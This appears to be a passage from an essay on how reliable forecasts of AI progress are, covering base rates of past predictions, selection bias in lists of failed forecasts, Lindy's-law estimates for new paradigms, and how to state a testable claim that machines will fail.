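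These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect forgotten cases, because people like to tell stories about barriers that fell and tend to abandon problems that nobody can solve. Newcomb recalled that Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to bring down rain with explosives. The attempt failed, and few people now mention it alongside the nineteenth century's successes. Forgetting can also hide successes, because a barrier that fell within a year may never have become famous. Some barriers counted as having held may also fall later.

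Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent, like separate tosses of a bent coin, but barriers in computing aren't. Smaller transistors brought more memory, faster processors and cheaper machines at once, so three fallen barriers may be evidence of only one success. If six of the nine fell for the same reason, it may be fairer to count those six as one.

| What goes into the count | Fell | Held | Chance that the next one falls |
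|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 remembered barriers | 9 | 3 | 10/14 = 71% |
| With the 6 forgotten ones | 9 | 9 | 10/20 = 50% |
| Six of the fallen ones counted as one | 4 | 9 | 5/15 = 33% |
| The 6 forgotten ones also counted as one | 4 | 4 | 5/10 = 50% |

The answer ranges from 33 to 71 per cent, although no machine has changed. A count like this might be a reasonable starting point for a barrier we know nothing else about, but we usually know more. The nine barriers that fell are irrelevant if the barrier in question is the speed of light, and if it is the price of memory, past memory prices are much better evidence than a mixed list of barriers.

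### The record of AI forecasts

The best-known AI forecasts were too optimistic. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, also includes his 1965 forecast that machines could do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

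A list of forecasts that someone chose because they were wrong can't show how often forecasters are wrong. Donald Michie surveyed 63 computing researchers in the early 1970s, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found their forecasts more pessimistic than the six early public statements it had collected, and not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys. The comparison is rough because Michie offered no options between twenty and fifty years. Still, AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that researchers didn't simply predict "twenty years" every year, and notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys.

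Armstrong and colleagues used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The standard deviation of those dates, excluding any after 2100, was 26 years, so most of the predictions must be wrong by a wide margin whenever human-level AI arrives. Over a third predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and forecasts whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern as the rest.

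*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) also reported that experts' predictions were no different from other people's. This was a mistake because the data didn't record who was an expert, as Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Moravec and several others therefore appeared both as experts and as non-experts.

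Grace also published a new analysis by Armstrong, which sorts the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it to take over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The groups look different, but this doesn't show that the AGI researchers knew more, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction. He still thought experts were poor at predicting AI dates, because they disagree widely, many of their past predictions had failed, and AI forecasters rarely get the quick feedback that people need to develop expertise.

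This collection is also less useful for judging claims that AI will always fail, because its statistics on 95 dated predictions leave out the most extreme pessimists, who think human-level AI will never arrive and so don't give a date.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected mistakes by pessimists in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He used "failure of nerve" for experts, such as Newcomb, who have all the relevant facts and still can't accept what follows from them. Clarke also wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong.

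Clarke's examples show that eminent people can be badly wrong about what is possible. They don't support his claim that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably" wrong, because he chose them for being wrong. A fair count would also include the many people, rarely written about, who have correctly told an inventor that a perpetual motion machine wouldn't work.

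A survey avoids this problem because the researchers choose whom to ask before anyone knows the answers. In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do various tasks, and 352 replied. Their median date for a machine that could write a high-school essay was 2026, three or four years too late, since ChatGPT could do it at the end of 2022.

Armstrong and colleagues found that credentials were a poor guide to who would be right. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong and colleagues thought this should have been the most reliable forecast of its time, yet Dreyfus, an outsider, did much better.

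"The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions" reported in 2014 that machines still hadn't mastered any of the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. Machines now use language well, so someone scoring the Dartmouth and Dreyfus forecasts today would give Dartmouth more credit for believing that machines could do these things, though not for its timetable. Dreyfus would still get credit for seeing how hard language would be, but he would be marked down further for suggesting that digital computers were near their limit.

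Muehlhauser (2016) considered whether we should correct today's forecasts for past over-optimism. Such a correction can justify a later date, but it can't justify predicting that machines will never succeed. For example, a digital machine passed the imitation game about 25 years later than Turing forecast.

### "Never" and "not soon"

People who think AI needs a fundamentally new method, or paradigm, often conclude that human-level AI must be far away. Scott Alexander criticises this inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He grants for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, and asks how long a new paradigm would take to arrive.

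He answers with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. He dates deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance that big in sixteen years. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the smaller advance will come within three years, and the same chance that the larger one will come within five.

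His numbers follow from the assumption that we are at a random point in the gap between two advances. If t years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next arrives within x years is

x / (t + x)

With t = 9, the chance that the next advance comes within three years is 3/12, or 25 per cent, and the chance that it comes within nine is 9/18, or 50 per cent. The chance that it comes within 27 years is still only 27/36, or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that it takes longer. For an advance as big as deep learning, there is a 25 per cent chance that it takes longer than 48 years. Someone arguing that AGI is far away can quote these figures just as fairly.

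Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks places the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 just before deep learning. Someone using the formula in 1976, nine years after the perceptron, would have expected the next landmark by 1985. Deep learning came in 2010, 34 years after the prediction, and the formula would have given a wait that long only a 21 per cent chance. This doesn't count heavily against the formula, but it shows how little the dates alone tell us.

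The formula also gives the chance of some big advance, but AGI may need a particular one. If only half of such advances would be enough, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and is enough falls to about 12 per cent.

Alexander gives other reasons to expect a short delay. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously, and companies already own the computers needed to scale up a new method. He also expects them to search much harder for a new method if scaling stops working. The computers would help only if that method suits existing chips. Hooker described how a lack of suitable hardware held back neural networks.

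Commenters on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten discussed the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that a system trained to imitate people can't become a continual learner, meaning one that keeps changing its parameters as it works. One commenter had believed that nobody can predict how long this problem will take to solve, but still found Alexander's post persuasive. Another thought the obstacle to continual learning was mostly commercial, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model and would have to start again whenever the company released a new one.

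If nobody can predict how long a solution will take, it could take two years or fifty. Armstrong and colleagues similarly separate problems that need only hard work from those that need new ideas. They compare the second kind to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture, and ask how anyone would forecast the date of its proof. Evidence that AI needs a new idea should therefore make us less certain about dates, including late ones.

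Another commenter wanted people who expect AGI soon to compare their forecasts carefully with the many that failed, and to explain why the same blind spots don't affect them. This is a fair demand, and citing Lindy's law doesn't satisfy it. Critics who predict failure should give the same explanation, since Newcomb was not the only critic whose prediction of failure turned out to be wrong.

### What a testable claim must state

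If a digital machine ever does the task, that will disprove the prediction that none ever will and confirm the prediction that one eventually will. As long as no machine succeeds, both sides could keep their positions for centuries without being proved wrong, because supporters of the second prediction can always ask for more time.

Even philosophical arguments can sometimes yield a testable claim. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following written instructions. He concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either, but he put no limit on how well it could perform. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew a prediction from the intuition behind his argument. If one team tries to pass the imitation game with an ordinary computer and another with brain-like parts, the second should be more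 likely to succeed, other things being equal. Ordinary computers have since passed, but no team with brain-like parts has had comparable funding, so other things haven't been equal. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a claim derived this way is usually weaker than the original, and that the original author may disown it.

A prediction has to be worded precisely enough for someone else to score. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions about 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and gave these to nine volunteers. In 531 assessments, the volunteers judged the statements true or weakly true 43 per cent of the time, a respectable result for detailed forecasts ten years ahead. Reviews that Kurzweil himself had commissioned put his score at 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

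A claim of failure that people can test has to state a class, a task, a resource and a date. The argument about continual learning could take this form:

| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Systems whose neural networks keep fixed parameters after release, with any other software added | People argue afterwards about whether tools count |
| Task | Do an unfamiliar office job as well as a new employee after three months, at no more than the employee's pay, as judged by supervisors who see only the work | Critics can raise the standard, and developers can pick an easy job |
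| Resource | The ability to change the network's parameters while working | Nobody can tell which premise a success refutes |
| Date | Before 1 January 2032 | The claim can never be confirmed |

If a system with fixed parameters does the job by 2032, the critic was wrong to say the job requires the missing resource. If only systems that keep learning succeed, the critic was right about the class named in the prediction, but some digital machines can do the job. If no system succeeds by then, the critic was right about the date, and the claim that machines will never do the job becomes only slightly more likely.

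Newcomb's 1901 article came close to this standard. He specified the class of machines (those built from known metals and driven by known forces), the task (carrying one man from place to place at pleasure) and the missing resource (a new metal or a new force), but gave no date. Because he was so specific, the Wrights' flights refuted a definite premise, that the task required a new metal or force.
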